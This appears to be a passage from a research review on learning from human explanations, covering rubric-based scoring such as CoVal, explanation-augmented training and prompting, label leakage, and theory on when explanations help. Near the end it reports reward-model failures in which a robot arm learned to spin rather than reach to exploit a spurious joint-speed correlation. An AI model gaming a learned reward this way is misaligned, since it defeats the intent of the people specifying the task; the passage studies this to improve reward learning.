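With explanations, about 2,000 labelled examples of couples were as useful as 22,000 without them. Murty and colleagues took a minute or less to write each explanation. The last row of the table suggests that the meaning of the explanations mattered, although random words helped somewhat on the first task.

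*Exploring Automatically Perturbed Natural Language Explanations in Relation Extraction* (Cui and Chen, 2023) casts doubt on that conclusion. Murty and colleagues had kept BERT fixed while training the classifier. When Cui and Chen trained BERT as well, which is more common, explanations helped less and random words did about as well as real ones. With BERT fixed, real explanations did better than random words for couples but not for diseases, which contradicts the earlier result. Cui and Chen also replaced the explanations with meaningless trainable vectors, which scored 1.15 points higher than ExpBERT on average. They suggest that explanations mostly gave the network extra inputs to adjust. Random image regions likewise did as well as relevant ones in visual question answering.

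Much larger language models can follow an instruction without this kind of training. In *Language Models in the Loop* (2022), people write questions for a language model, and its answers serve as the votes of labelling functions. The rest of the process stays the same.

### Rubrics

The current version of this idea is the rubric, a list of criteria that a language model checks one by one to score a new answer. OpenAI's dataset *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) contains rubrics based on criteria that members of the public rated and wrote. About 1,000 people from 19 countries read questions on contested subjects, such as whether a universal basic income would help the US economy. For each question, they ranked four answers and then rated six ready-made criteria from −10 (avoid this) to 10 (do this). They could also add their own criteria, but the ratings partly reflect reasons that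 someone else had suggested.

After cleaning, the full version has around 15,000 criteria for 986 questions. An answer's score is the sum of the values of the criteria it meets, divided by the highest possible score. Each criterion's value is its average rating multiplied by the fourth root of the number of people who rated it. A criterion with an average rating of 6 from 16 people is worth 6 × 2 = 12, while one that a single person wrote and rated 9 is worth 9. A shorter version, CoVal-core, keeps up to four highly rated, compatible criteria per question and counts them equally.

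To test the rubrics, Hitzig and colleagues asked 982 people, including 297 who were new to the study, to rank new sets of answers to 140 of the questions. Individuals preferred the higher-scoring answer a little over 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The result was similar for new and returning participants. Scores matched the crowd's combined ranking more often, on 75% of pairs with the full rubrics and 76% with CoVal-core. Predictions were more reliable when the two answers' scores were further apart.

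It is hard to say how much people's own reasons contributed to this. *PReMISE* (2026), an audit of rubrics from different sources, found that criteria derived only from a description of the task had an average accuracy of 68.2% across four preference datasets. That figure isn't directly comparable with CoVal's, because CoVal's questions were chosen to divide people. A fair test of CoVal would include rubrics derived only from the task description, on the same questions. Human-written criteria do seem to have an advantage elsewhere. *RubricBench* (2026) found that language models judged answers less accurately with their own rubrics than with human ones, and that extra computation did not close the gap.

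Other methods infer criteria from preference comparisons. In *CDRRM* (2026), a language model compares the chosen and rejected answers, writes criteria that might explain the choice, and keeps them only if applying them leads to the same choice. This check is similar to BabbleLabble's semantic filter. *Support Vector Rubrics* (2026) collects such criteria in a shared bank and combines judgments on the relevant ones into a single margin between two answers, much as BabbleLabble combines votes. OpenAI has searched for rubrics that agree with an existing reward model to find out what the model has learned.

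Criteria found this way are guesses about why people chose as they did. For the toy box, "it is red" would reproduce every choice in the training data and pass the filter. *RLBFF* (2025) stays closer to people's reasons. It converts their written feedback on answers into principles that an answer either meets or fails, then trains reward models on the results.

### What gets lost

Turning an explanation into a rule or rubric can remove its exceptions. One participant in CoVal wanted the answer about basic income to stay neutral unless there was overwhelming evidence either way. The matching criterion in CoVal-core is to give thorough pros and cons so that users can form their own conclusions, with no exception for strong evidence.

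Turning explanations into rules can also remove information about how much each reason matters. The 2017 email parser ignored words like "usually" and "always". *Zero-shot Learning of Classifiers from Natural Language Quantification* (Srivastava, Labutov and Mitchell, 2018) later used them to guide training. CoVal-core has a similar problem because it counts all its criteria equally. For example, one question comes from a manager who wants to avoid hiring women. An answer that warned of the legal risks, challenged the stereotype and praised women in leadership, but then suggested advertising only to men, would score 0.75. An answer that gave only the legal warning, without suggesting such advertising, would score 0.5.

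The full version has weights, but averaging them hides disagreement. If half of the participants rate a criterion 8 and the other half rate it −8, its average weight is 0, the same as for a criterion that nobody cares about.

Vague terms are another difficulty. The email parser could not represent about a quarter of the statements, such as one about "weird addresses", so it ignored them. A language model can label addresses as weird or not, but its labels may not match what the person who wrote the statement meant. Hitzig and colleagues removed criteria that were too subjective or unclear to apply, which may have discarded some real preferences that people had expressed badly.

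People may also care about things that no criterion covers. BabbleLabble could partly make up for this because its final classifier learned from wording that nobody had mentioned, but a score based only on a rubric cannot. In *JudgmentBench* (2026), annotators who compared answers directly detected deliberate differences in quality substantially better than those who used rubrics, in less than half the time. The rubrics in that study may have been poor. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) adds criteria throughout training to fill such gaps, based on comparisons between a model's answers. This improved results by up to 8 percentage points over training with human-written rubrics alone.

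## Do free-text explanations help language models learn a task?

A language model can train directly on the words of an explanation, so nobody has to turn it into a rule or a rubric. Researchers have used explanations in four main ways: training a model to predict a person's explanation along with the label, training a small model on explanations that a larger one wrote, putting explanations in a prompt, and training a reinforcement learning agent to predict them. The main experiments date from 2018 to 2023 and used models that are now long out of date, so their figures are mostly of historical interest.

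Explanations add text to each example, and extra text can change how a model learns regardless of the text's content. A shuffled control tests for this by pairing each example with another example's explanation, in the same way as the random regions in visual question answering. A length-matched control uses unrelated text of the same length. If researchers shuffle explanations only between examples with the same label, the text can still reveal the label, but the reasoning no longer fits the example.

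### Predicting a person's explanation

*e-SNLI* (Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2018) added explanations to a dataset of about 570,000 sentence pairs. Workers saw each pair with its correct label, highlighted the essential words, and wrote an explanation that reused at least half of them. In one pair, an adult holds a stick in the first sentence and walks away empty-handed in the second. The worker explained that these contradict each other because holding a stick means using one's hands. The researchers checked 1,000 explanations and found an error rate of about 10% overall and about 20% for pairs where the second sentence follows from the first, partly because workers often just repeated a sentence from the pair.

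They trained a network to predict the label and write the explanation, using this loss:

$$L = \alpha L_{\text{label}} + (1-\alpha) L_{\text{explanation}}$$

Both terms are negative log probabilities, but the explanation term sums the penalties for every word. Suppose the network gives the correct label a probability of 0.84 and each word of a 16-word explanation a probability of 0.1. The label penalty is 0.17 and the explanation penalty is 37. With α at 0.6, the value Camburu and colleagues chose, the weighted penalties are 0.10 and 15, so nearly all of the loss still comes from the explanation.

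Over five runs, the network got an average of 83.96% of labels right, compared with 84.01% for the same network without explanations. It labelled 80 of the first 100 test pairs correctly, but only 35% of its explanations for those 80 were correct. In another version, one network wrote the explanation and a second chose the label from the explanation alone. This raised the share of correct explanations to 64% but lowered label accuracy to 81.7%.

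Explanations might still improve the way a network represents sentences. To test this, Camburu and colleagues reused the representations in ten other tasks, such as judging product reviews. Their control was a network that had to reproduce the two input sentences instead of explaining how they were related. Compared with a network trained on labels alone, the control was significantly worse on six tasks and better on two, while the network trained on explanations was significantly better on four and worse on one. The gains from explanations were therefore small, but they didn't come just from making the network write extra text. Reproducing a sentence is quite different from explaining a label, though, so shuffled explanations would have been a closer comparison.

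The benefit barely carried over to new kinds of text. On MNLI, accuracy was 57.0% without explanations and 57.2% with them. The researchers checked some test pairs by hand, and only 2% of the explanations for correctly labelled pairs were correct.

It isn't clear that the sentences taught models more than the highlights did. Hartmann and Sonntag describe a later comparison on e-SNLI in which the two had similar effects, possibly because workers reused the highlighted words in their explanations.

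### Explanations that give the answer away

The e-SNLI workers knew the correct label when they wrote their explanations, and their wording reveals it. A network given only the explanation, without either sentence, got 96.8% of the labels right. This is called label leakage, and a model that depends on it will do poorly when no one has written an explanation.

Explanations don't always leak the label. Camburu and colleagues point out that "a woman is a person" could explain either why "a woman is in the park" implies that a person is there or why it contradicts a claim that nobody is there. A model would have to read the sentences as well as the explanation to know which label was correct.

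Rajani, McCann and colleagues (2019), in *Explain Yourself!*, measured the effect on multiple-choice questions about everyday life. One question asks what people do during their time off work, and the correct answer is "take trips". The worker's explanation mentions taking trips. In their dataset, CoS-E, 58% of the explanations contain the correct answer. The table shows how BERT performed on 950 questions with three options each:

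| What BERT received | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Questions only | 63.8% |
| Explanations in training, none in the test | 65.5% |
| Explanations in both, but only those that share no words with the options | 67.6% |
| Highlighted words in both | 70.0% |
| Explanations in both, without the question | 84.5% |
| Explanations in both, with the question | 89.8% |

BERT did much better when given an explanation instead of the question. When explanations could not share words with the options, the improvement shrank from 26 points to about 4. That comparison may exaggerate the role of leakage, because only 23% of the explanations met that condition. The 1.7-point gain from using explanations only in training is a fairer measure of what BERT learned, but it amounts to just 16 questions.

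Rajani and colleagues trained OpenAI's first GPT model to write explanations from the question and the options, so that explanations would be available at test time without using the correct answer. BERT's accuracy rose to 72.6%. On a harder version with five options, however, the generated explanations lowered accuracy from 56.7% to 55.7%, while using human explanations only in training raised it to 58.2%. BERT also could not reliably reject bad explanations. When the researchers replaced the explanations for 50 questions with misleading ones, accuracy fell from 60% to 30%, below the 50% it reached without explanations.

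Four years later, Yao, Sen and colleagues (2023), in *Are Human Explanations Always Helpful?*, repeated such comparisons on five sets of human explanations. ECQA contains longer explanations of the five-option questions, covering every option. ComVE asks which of two sentences goes against common sense. These are the results for T5-base, a language model with 220 million parameters:

| Dataset | No explanations | Explanations in the test only | Explanations in training and test |
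|---|---|---|---|
| ECQA | 57.2% | 74.6% | 98.9% |
| CoS-E, five options | 60.8% | 61.0% | 80.3% |
| CoS-E, three options | 69.5% | 64.5% | 87.8% |
| e-SNLI | 90.7% | 67.6% | 98.1% |
| ComVE | 88.0% | 52.7% | 94.9% |

When T5 had not been trained to use explanations, giving it them lowered its accuracy on three of the five datasets. On neutral pairs in e-SNLI, accuracy fell by more than 40%. Yao and colleagues suspect that negation was part of the problem, since workers often explained these pairs by writing that one thing does not imply another.

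Yao and colleagues also trained T5 with explanations and tested it without them on ECQA and the three-option version of CoS-E. It did worse than a model that had never seen an explanation, and extra training examples made little difference. This result contradicts the small gain that Rajani and colleagues found with BERT. Yao and colleagues conclude that T5 had come to rely on the explanations instead of learning the knowledge in them. Having T5 predict the explanation as well as the label also lowered accuracy, from 69.5% to 64.6% on CoS-E and from 57.2% to 51.3% on ECQA.

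Yao and colleagues nevertheless argue that the CoS-E explanations are useful, even though people had judged them noisy. They score a set of explanations by adding two changes in accuracy, one from supplying explanations only during testing and one from supplying them during both training and testing. ECQA scores 0.174 + 0.417 = 0.591, the highest of the five sets. But explanations that only stated the correct answer would also score highly. ECQA's explanations also average 64 words or word fragments, compared with 9 for the five-option version of CoS-E, so a higher score could reflect better reasoning, more leakage of the answer, or more text.

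### Explanations written by a larger model

Predicting explanations worked better when a larger model wrote them and the smaller model learned to produce labels and explanations separately. In *Distilling Step-by-Step!*, Hsieh, Li and colleagues (2023) used PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, to write the explanations. For each task, people wrote roughly ten examples with explanations, which PaLM used as a guide to explain thousands more. For a question about how much more carpet a room needs, the explanation might include the rule that area is length times width, which a small model would otherwise have to learn from many examples.

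Each training example for the small model, T5, has one of two tags, which determines whether T5 should output the label or the explanation. As in the e-SNLI experiment, the loss is a weighted sum of the label and explanation penalties. After training, developers use only the label tag, so T5 needs no explanation to make a prediction. This avoids the leakage problem at test time.

| How the 220-million-parameter T5 was trained | e-SNLI | ANLI (harder sentence pairs) | Everyday questions | Maths problems |
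|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 88.4% | 43.6% | 62.2% | 62.6% |
| Explanation and label in one output | 88.9% | 43.5% | 61.4% | 63.0% |
| Separate outputs, explanations from a 20-billion-parameter model | 89.1% | 48.2% | 63.3% | 63.0% |
| Separate outputs, explanations from PaLM | 89.5% | 49.6% | 63.3% | 65.5% |

The separate outputs may help explain why Hsieh and colleagues saw a benefit where Yao and colleagues saw a loss. Putting the label and the explanation in one output also lowered accuracy on two of the four tasks in Hsieh and colleagues' study. The two studies also differed in where their explanations came from.

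The method saved much more data on some tasks than on others. To do better than it did with labels alone on the full set, T5 needed only 12.5% of the examples on e-SNLI, 25% on ANLI and 80% on the maths problems. A larger T5, with 770 million parameters, outperformed PaLM on ANLI after training on 80% of the data, though PaLM had only the examples in its prompt to learn from.

The comparisons with labels alone and with a single output don't control for the amount of text. Explanations from PaLM worked at least as well as those from the smaller model on every task, which suggests their quality matters. But the two models' explanations may also have differed in length and style. Training on PaLM's explanations in shuffled order would have shown how much of the six-point gain on ANLI came from their content.

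### Explanations in a prompt

People can also explain the examples in a prompt, which requires no training. In *The Unreliability of Explanations in Few-shot Prompting for Textual Reasoning*, Ye and Durrett (2022) tested four models on 250 questions from each of three tasks. One task used simple artificial puzzles, such as using a list of short statements to identify who hangs out with a student. The control was a prompt with the same kind of examples but no explanations.

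They also varied the order. If the model writes its explanation first, the explanation can affect its answer. If it answers first, any benefit has to come from the explanations already in the prompt. The table shows the results for three of the models:

| Model and task | No explanations | Explanation, then answer | Answer, then explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT, puzzles | 40.5% | 29.6% | 40.2% |
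| InstructGPT, puzzles | 54.8% | 58.5% | 53.6% |
| text-davinci-002, puzzles | 72.0% | 86.9% | 81.1% |
| OPT, e-SNLI | 44.0% | 39.3% | 43.4% |
| InstructGPT, e-SNLI | 56.8% | 41.8% | 59.4% |
| text-davinci-002, e-SNLI | 69.1% | 75.6% | 69.4% |

Only text-davinci-002, the strongest model, clearly benefited. On the puzzles, it gained 9 points even when it answered before explaining, so it learned something from the explanations in the prompt. On e-SNLI, it improved only when it explained before answering, and the result varied widely with the choice of examples. On the third task, questions about several paragraphs of text, explaining first raised the average accuracy of all four models by 3 to 5 points.

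The explanations the models wrote were often false. When InstructGPT answered the puzzles before explaining, 95% of its explanations supported its answer, but only 52% matched the facts in the puzzle. In 90% of cases, the facts in the explanation and the answer were either both right or both wrong. Ye and Durrett used this pattern to estimate which answers to trust, which improved results on all three tasks.

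### Agents that predict explanations

The clearest evidence that an explanation's content matters comes from reinforcement learning. In *Tell me why!*, Lampinen, Roy and colleagues (2021) placed a simulated agent in a room with four objects and rewarded it for choosing the odd one out, such as the only green object. During training, the agent also had to predict short explanations of which features made a choice right or wrong. A program generated the explanations, and the agent didn't need them in the test.

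Agents trained this way solved the task more than 90% of the time in both two-dimensional and three-dimensional rooms. Without explanations, agents in the three-dimensional rooms did little better than guessing. Training agents to reconstruct the images they saw did not work as well as explanations, although an image contains far more information than a sentence.

Another experiment resembles the toy-box problem. In training, the correct object was unique in colour, shape and texture, so agents could not tell from the reward which feature mattered. In the test, one object was unique in colour, another in shape and a third in texture. Agents trained without explanations mostly chose the object with the unique colour. Lampinen and colleagues trained other agents to predict explanations that mentioned only colour, only shape or only texture. More than 85% of the time, these agents chose the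 object that was unique in the feature their explanations mentioned. They all had the same reward and predicted the same kind of sentence, so extra text alone cannot account for their different choices.

The researchers also replaced the explanations with irrelevant ones. Explanations drawn at random from any possible room did not help. Explanations that fitted the current room but ignored the agent's actions helped much less than the real ones.

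In a harder version, the agent had to find out which feature determined the reward. It had three trials in which it could change an object's colour, shape or texture and see whether choosing the odd one out earned a reward. A fourth trial, with ten times the reward, tested what it had learned. Only agents trained with explanations learned to experiment.

Giving the agents explanations as input, without requiring them to predict those explanations, didn't help. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that an agent can ignore an input more easily than something it has to predict. T5 and BERT did use the explanations they received, but those explanations often contained the answer.

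This was an ideal setting for learning from explanations, because the program always gave a true explanation in a consistent form and repeated similar ones throughout training. People's explanations are less regular and sometimes wrong, so it may take more of them to get the same effect. Most of the experimental conditions had only two to five runs.

### Which explanations people prefer

Developers who collect model-written explanations could use people's preferences to choose among them. In *Rethinking Human Preference Evaluation of LLM Rationales*, Li, Ganti and colleagues (2025) studied what predicts those preferences. They used 1,367 maths and logic questions from Chatbot Arena, where people compare two models' answers, and 80 questions from MT-Bench, a smaller benchmark. People and language models scored the explanations on 12 qualities. The researchers then trained a program to predict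 the preferred explanation from these scores and measured how much each quality affected its predictions.

Correctness, completeness and plausibility were among the strongest predictors overall. Li and colleagues define plausibility as sounding right, whether or not the explanation is true. With GPT-4o's scores, plausibility ranked first on both datasets. With human scores, completeness ranked first on Chatbot Arena and correctness ranked first on MT-Bench, where plausibility wasn't in the top five. Three of the researchers provided the human scores. People who compare answers on other subjects may care about different qualities.

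## Under what conditions can an explanation help at all?

Explanations have raised accuracy in some experiments and made no difference in others, sometimes on the same dataset. Theory and experiments with artificial data suggest that an explanation helps only under three conditions. It has to be true, or at least not wrong in the same way as other people's explanations. It has to add information that the model doesn't already have and couldn't easily learn from the labels. And it has to come in a form the model can use.

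### One explanation in three roles

Hase and Bansal start from a standard description of training, which looks for the model parameters θ that are most probable given the inputs X and the labels Y:

$$\hat{\theta} = \arg\max_\theta \; p(Y \mid X, \theta)\, p(\theta)$$

An explanation can be added to the inputs X, added to the targets Y, or used as a prior to change p(θ), where p(θ) is how plausible the parameters are before training.

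A teacher can sometimes give a model the same information in more than one way, such as through data or through the prior. Suppose a model predicts y = θx and the only data point is x = 1, y = 1. If the prior is centred on 0 and counts as much as one data point, the best estimate of θ is 0.5. A teacher who knows that θ should be 2 could bring the estimate to 2 either by adding an invented data point at x = 1, y = 5 or by moving the centre of the prior to 3.

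How a model uses explanations is therefore partly a practical choice. Hase and Bansal used them as inputs. In the studies they reviewed, training a model to write explanations had not improved its accuracy, although Hsieh and colleagues later improved accuracy that way. Hase and Bansal's model retrieves explanations of similar training examples, but never the explanation of the example it is labeling, which could give away the label.

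### When labels are enough

Hase and Bansal invented a counting task to control exactly what each explanation contained. Each example is a sequence of 20 whole numbers, and its label depends on which of two numbers appears more often. The pair to compare varies between sequences. The first number in the sequence, the index, stands for a hidden set of four numbers. The second, the indicator, is 1 if the pair is the first two of the four and 2 if it is the last two.

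In one sequence, the index is 962, which stands for 80, 40, 17 and 27, and the indicator is 1. The label is 1 because the sequence contains more 80s than 40s. The explanation lists the index and its four numbers. Without the explanation, a model has to work out what 962 stands for from labelled sequences, or guess from the numbers that appear most often.

Hase and Bansal trained RoBERTa on 5,000 sequences. When these shared only a few indexes, it worked out the rules from the labels and did as well as a model that received the right numbers with every sequence. Explanations would have been redundant. With 500 indexes, there were only ten sequences for each, and explanations made a large difference:

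| Training data with 500 indexes | Accuracy on new sequences |
|---|---|
| 5,000 sequences, no explanations | 62% |
| 50,000 sequences, no explanations | 87% |
| 5,000 sequences, with retrieved explanations | over 98% |

In this task, explanations would be worth collecting even if labelling and explaining a sequence took ten times as long as labelling it alone. But Hase and Bansal designed the task so that explanations would contain exactly the information the model lacked.

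### When the model cannot use a true explanation

The model also had to find the right explanation. When Hase and Bansal removed the index from the sequences, accuracy fell from 98.6% to 54.7%, because nothing linked a new sequence to the explanations that applied to it.

An explanation also has to be relevant to other examples. In another test, every training sequence had a different index and the test sequences had new indexes, so no retrieved explanation was exactly right. Explanations raised accuracy by 7.6 points when similar indexes stood for similar numbers, and by 4.3 points when there was no such pattern.

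The most surprising failure involved a spurious cue. In the standard data, the pair of numbers that didn't matter predicted the label no better than chance (50%). Hase and Bansal changed the training data so that both pairs always gave the same answer, and left the test data unchanged. Test accuracy was only about 75%, even though the model always received the right explanations.

A model can score 75% by answering 1 whenever either pair would give that answer. This strategy is always right when the pairs agree, which is half the time in the test, and right half the time when they disagree. The model probably did something like this because it could not learn from the labels what the indicator was for. Both pairs worked equally well in the data from which it had to learn how to use the explanations.

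Simpler explanations were no better. When Hase and Bansal gave only the two numbers that mattered as the explanation, accuracy was again about 75%, even when the two pairs were unrelated in training. A person would take the two numbers as an instruction to count them, but the model treated them as two more numbers at the end of a sequence.

Lampinen and colleagues' simulated agents learned from explanations which of several equally predictive features mattered, but only if they had to predict the explanations. Explanations given as inputs didn't help, which fits the failure in the counting task. A model that already understands "because it is larger" may avoid the problem, since it doesn't have to learn what the words mean from the labels. Hase and Bansal expected language models to acquire this kind of understanding in pretraining.

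### No clear gain on real datasets

Hase and Bansal then applied their method to e-SNLI, TACRED and SemEval. The table shows some of the results:

| Dataset and number of training examples | No explanations | Retrieved explanations |
|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI, 5,000 | 84.8% | 85.0% |
| e-SNLI, 549,367 | 91.1% | 91.4% |
| TACRED, 5,000 | 84.2% | 84.5% |
| TACRED, 10,000 | 85.5% | 86.1% |
| SemEval, 7,016 | 76.9% | 76.9% |

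None of the nine comparisons showed a statistically significant gain from explanations. Doubling the labelled TACRED examples from 5,000 to 10,000, without explanations, raised accuracy by a statistically significant 1.3 points.

TACRED had only 169 explanations and SemEval 203, so these were not strong tests. Wang and colleagues, who collected those explanations, found that they improved results on both datasets, but the comparison was with a classifier that had few labels, while Hase and Bansal's model had at least 5,000 labels. The explanations may have helped only when labels were scarce. That can't fully explain the different results, because the two studies also used different methods.

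Hase and Bansal could not determine why explanations failed on the real datasets. They expected that as language models improved, they would need fewer explanations because they contained more knowledge, but would also get better at using the ones they received. Their results come from a model released in 2019 and don't show which of these trends has been stronger since.

### How much data a named feature can save

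Suppose 10 out of 1,000 features matter. Identifying them takes roughly 10 × log₂(1000/10), or 66 bits of information. A yes/no label provides at most one bit, so a learner needs on the order of 66 labels. If people name the relevant features instead, the learner needs 10 reasons, one for each feature. With a million features, it would need about 166 labels but the same 10 reasons. These figures ignore constants, so they are useful only as a rough comparison.

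That assumes nobody repeats a feature. If each person names one of the ten at random, it takes an average of 29 reasons for all ten to come up.

In *Learning with feature feedback*, Poulis and Dasgupta (2017) prove a similar result for sorting documents by subject. Each document is a mixture of topics, and only some topics predict a label. An annotator labels a document "politics" and highlights a word such as "filibuster". The program counts this as a vote linking that word's topic to politics, so the vote also affects documents that use other words from the same topic.

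If the predictive topics are equally common, the number of documents people must annotate grows in proportion to |P| ln(Tk), where |P| is the number of predictive topics, T is the total number of topics and k is the number of labels. Adding irrelevant topics therefore increases the number of documents only slightly. Without highlights, even finding an assignment of labels to topics that could have produced the data is NP-hard, so no known method can do it efficiently in every case.

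The guarantee assumes that annotators' highlights do not systematically link a topic to the wrong label or systematically avoid an informative topic. Occasional mistakes do not violate either assumption.

Poulis and Dasgupta also propose a gentler method for linear classifiers. Training normally penalises large weights on all features equally, but their method weakens the penalty on the features people name. In the example with 1,000 features, suppose all features have values of similar size and people name the right 10. Making the penalty on those 10 features 20 times weaker tightens the theoretical limit on error about as much as collecting 17 times as many labels. In practice, the benefit may be smaller, because the limit describes the worst case.

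Explanations help less as labels accumulate. In simulations on six document collections, highlighting words that were only moderately predictive helped when labels were scarce but hurt slightly when labels were plentiful.

### Correcting a mistake by comparison

People may find it easier to say how two things differ than to name everything that matters. *Learning from discriminative feature feedback* (Dasgupta, Dey and colleagues, 2018) describes a program that classifies each animal by comparing it with one it has already seen. It classifies a seahorse as a mammal because it resembles a horse. A person replies that the seahorse is a fish and that, unlike a horse, it lives in water. The program then adds "does not live in water" to its rule for animals like horses.

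The feature only has to separate a group of fish that includes seahorses from a group of mammals that includes horses. It doesn't have to separate all fish from all mammals, so living in water can be the feature even though whales also live in water. If the animals fall into m such groups, the program makes at most m² mistakes, or 100 for 10 groups, however many features there are. In one run on a dataset of 101 animals, the program made 14 mistakes.

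The guarantee requires that every group have a single label and that a single feature separate any two groups with different labels. It becomes useless if nearly every animal needs its own group, because m² is then larger than the number of animals. A reviewer of *Learning from discriminative feature feedback* objected that the method seems to shift all the work of building the model to the user. The objection has some merit, because every condition in the program's rules comes from a person's answer. The program needs fewer examples, but people have to do the extra work of thinking about features.

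### Ruling out models

An explanation can also rule out some of the models that training could produce. In *Learning with Explanation Constraints*, Pukdee, Sam and colleagues (2023) analyse constraints on how strongly a model's output responds to each feature. For the toy box, a constraint might require size to affect the reward more than colour does.

Their main result limits the error of the trained model to roughly the sum of two parts. The first is the error of the best model that satisfies the constraint. The second reflects the risk of choosing a worse model by chance, and it falls when there are more labels or fewer models to choose from. Under idealised assumptions and with many features, a constraint that keeps a linear model's weights within 30 degrees of the correct direction halves the second part, as would having about four times as many labels.

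A constraint does harm when it excludes the best model. More labels cannot correct this, because training can only choose among the models that remain. A slightly wrong constraint can therefore be useful with 50 labels and harmful with 50,000. Pukdee and colleagues let a model violate a constraint slightly.

They also tested imperfect constraints on YouTube comments and Yelp reviews. The constraints came from simple rules, such as treating the word "delicious" as a sign of a positive review. With few labels, their method was more accurate than training without explanations in most of the settings they tried.

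People usually explain only some of the training examples, so a constraint must also carry over to the rest. For example, "ignore the background" applies to any photograph. If the correct constraints for two examples are unrelated, explaining one reveals nothing about how the model should treat the other.

### Random and shared mistakes

Suppose 25 people each give a reason for the same kind of choice. Each names the true feature with probability 0.6 and otherwise names one of three wrong features at random. If a developer imposes every reason as a hard constraint on the example it came with, about 40% of the constraints will be based on a wrong feature. Counting the reasons as votes instead would give the true feature 15 votes on average and each wrong feature about 3.

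Voting works much less well when people make the same mistake:

| How people err | Expected votes for the true feature | Expected votes for each wrong feature named | Chance that a wrong feature ties or wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% are wrong, spread over three features | 15 | 3.3 | 0.5% |
| 40% are wrong, all naming the same feature | 15 | 10 | 15% |
| 60% are wrong, all naming the same feature | 10 | 15 | 85% |

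Individual people are as reliable in the first row as in the second, but the chance of a wrong result is about 30 times higher when their mistakes coincide. Collecting more reasons would reduce that chance in both rows, but would make the wrong result more certain in the last row. Pooling reasons doesn't help if everyone names the same wrong feature.

The counting task shows the benefit of averaging out random errors. Hase and Bansal randomly shifted each number in the explanations by up to 2 in either direction. When the model could combine several explanations, it still reached about 92% accuracy, compared with 98% for exact explanations.

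Dasgupta and Sabato (2020), in *Robust Learning from Discriminative Feature Feedback*, adapt the animal-classifying program to people who make mistakes. The program now changes a rule only after people have cited the same feature more than s times, where s is the largest number of mistaken answers that could share a wrong feature. If there are m groups and k exceptions, meaning examples such as penguins on which people may give any answer, the number of wrong predictions is at most:

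$$(m+k)\big((s+1)(m-1)+k+2\big)$$

With 5 groups and no exceptions, the limit is 30. It rises to 300 with 10 exceptions that all lead to different wrong features, and to 840 if all 10 lead to the same wrong feature. These are worst-case figures, and the developer has to know limits on m, k and s in advance.

People who confabulate may all give the same plausible reason. Agreement among annotators therefore doesn't prove that a reason is true, and a developer still has to test it on new choices, such as the pair of boxes with the colours swapped.

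## Can a stated reason stop a reward from depending on the wrong feature?

Tien and colleagues, whose feeding robot moved its spoon behind the patient's head, found a similar failure in a robot arm that had to reach for a target. The reward model got 96.6% of held-out comparisons right, but the arm trained on it succeeded in 10% of attempts, compared with 83% for an arm trained on the true reward. The first arm folded up and spun instead of reaching. Joint speed was slightly correlated with reward in the training recordings, and spinning let the arm move its joints much faster than in those recordings. The reward model gave the spinning arm an average score of 45 and the arm trained on the true reward an average of 3.

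The true reward did not depend on the speeds or angles of the joints. The arm did much better when Tien and colleagues removed such features from the reward model's input, and it did worse the more of these features they left in. They suggest asking people, where possible, which features matter and removing the rest.

This would not have fixed the feeding robot, because the spoon's position does matter, but the reward model measured it in the wrong way. "Because the spoon got closer to the mouth" would be a true reason, but in nearly all the recordings it fits the wrong measure as well as the right one. A reason is also useless if the reward model has no input for it. In one test, the reward model's input left out the food, and the robot brought the spoon to the patient's mouth but spilled what was on it. The robot succeeded 4% of the time, compared with 97% when the input included everything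 relevant.

### Asking which feature decided the choice

Basu, Singhal and Dragan (2018) had already asked people about features in *Learning from Richer Human Guidance*. Participants watched two simulated drives and chose the one they preferred. They then answered a feature query, which asked which of seven features was most responsible for their preference. The features included speed, distance to other cars and staying in the centre of the lane.

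The program assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of the features. It starts with many possible sets of weights, and each answer makes the sets that predicted it more probable. For the choice between drives, it uses the Bradley-Terry model. For the feature query, it assumes that the probability of naming feature f is:

$$P(f) = \frac{\exp(\beta\, w_f\, |\Delta_f|)}{\sum_j \exp(\beta\, w_j\, |\Delta_j|)}$$

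Here w is a feature's weight, Δ is how much the two drives differ on it, and β measures how reliably people identify the right feature. People are therefore most likely to name a feature that matters to them and differs a lot between the drives.

In the toy-box example, suppose the learner thinks the person cares about either size or colour, with a weight of 2 on one and 0 on the other. The boxes differ by 1 on both features, and β is 1. In both cases the person would choose the large red box with probability 0.88, so the choice doesn't help the learner tell which feature matters. The person would then give "size" as the reason with probability 0.88 if they care about size and 0.12 if they care about colour. If the learner starts with a probability of 0.5 that size matters, one answer of "size" raises it to 0.88, and a second raises it to 0.98.

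In simulations with 20 different sets of true weights, feature queries led to more accurate rewards from the same number of comparisons, even when the simulated people made mistakes. In a test with one set of true weights, letting them answer "I don't know" raised the probability that the program gave to weights close to the true ones from 0.6 to 0.8. When the program also tried to predict who would say "I don't know", that probability fell to 0.23, possibly because the prediction interfered with how it chose its questions.

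Basu and colleagues then tested the method on ten students. Each answered 20 questions with feature queries and 20 without, and then compared drives produced by the two learned rewards. They preferred the drive from the reward learned with feature queries 74% of the time. But the feature queries took more effort, requiring up to 20 extra answers, so 40 ordinary comparisons would have been a fairer baseline.

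In a pilot study, people's choices also seemed more reliable when they had to name a feature. For two drives whose rewards differ by 1, people would choose the better one an estimated 99.6% of the time if they had to name a feature and 83% of the time if they didn't. But the program selected different pairs of drives for the two methods. When people had to name a feature, the drives in each pair differed in only a few features, which may have made them easier to judge.

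### Comparing options feature by feature

A person can also compare two options on each feature separately. Peng, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Pragmatic Feature Preferences*, use the example of a forager choosing between mushrooms that vary in six features, such as colour, texture and smell. The forager says which mushroom is better overall, which has the better colour, which has the better texture, and so on. The reward model gives each feature a reward of its own and combines these into a weighted sum. Its training loss has two parts:

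$$L = (1-\lambda)\,L_{\text{options}} + \lambda\,L_{\text{features}}$$

Both parts use the Bradley-Terry penalty, −ln σ(difference in reward). The first applies it to whole mushrooms, and the second applies it to each feature and sums the results. A λ of 0.5 worked best.

Suppose someone prefers mushroom A overall and prefers its colour, but prefers B's texture. One reward model scores A 2 higher than B on colour and 1 lower on texture. Another scores A 1 lower on colour and 2 higher on texture. If each feature has a weight of 1, both models put A ahead by 1, so the options penalty is 0.31 for each. The features penalty is 0.44 for the first model and 3.44 for the second, which ranks the mushrooms incorrectly on both features. With λ at 0.5, the total loss is 0.38 for the first model and 1.88 for the second.

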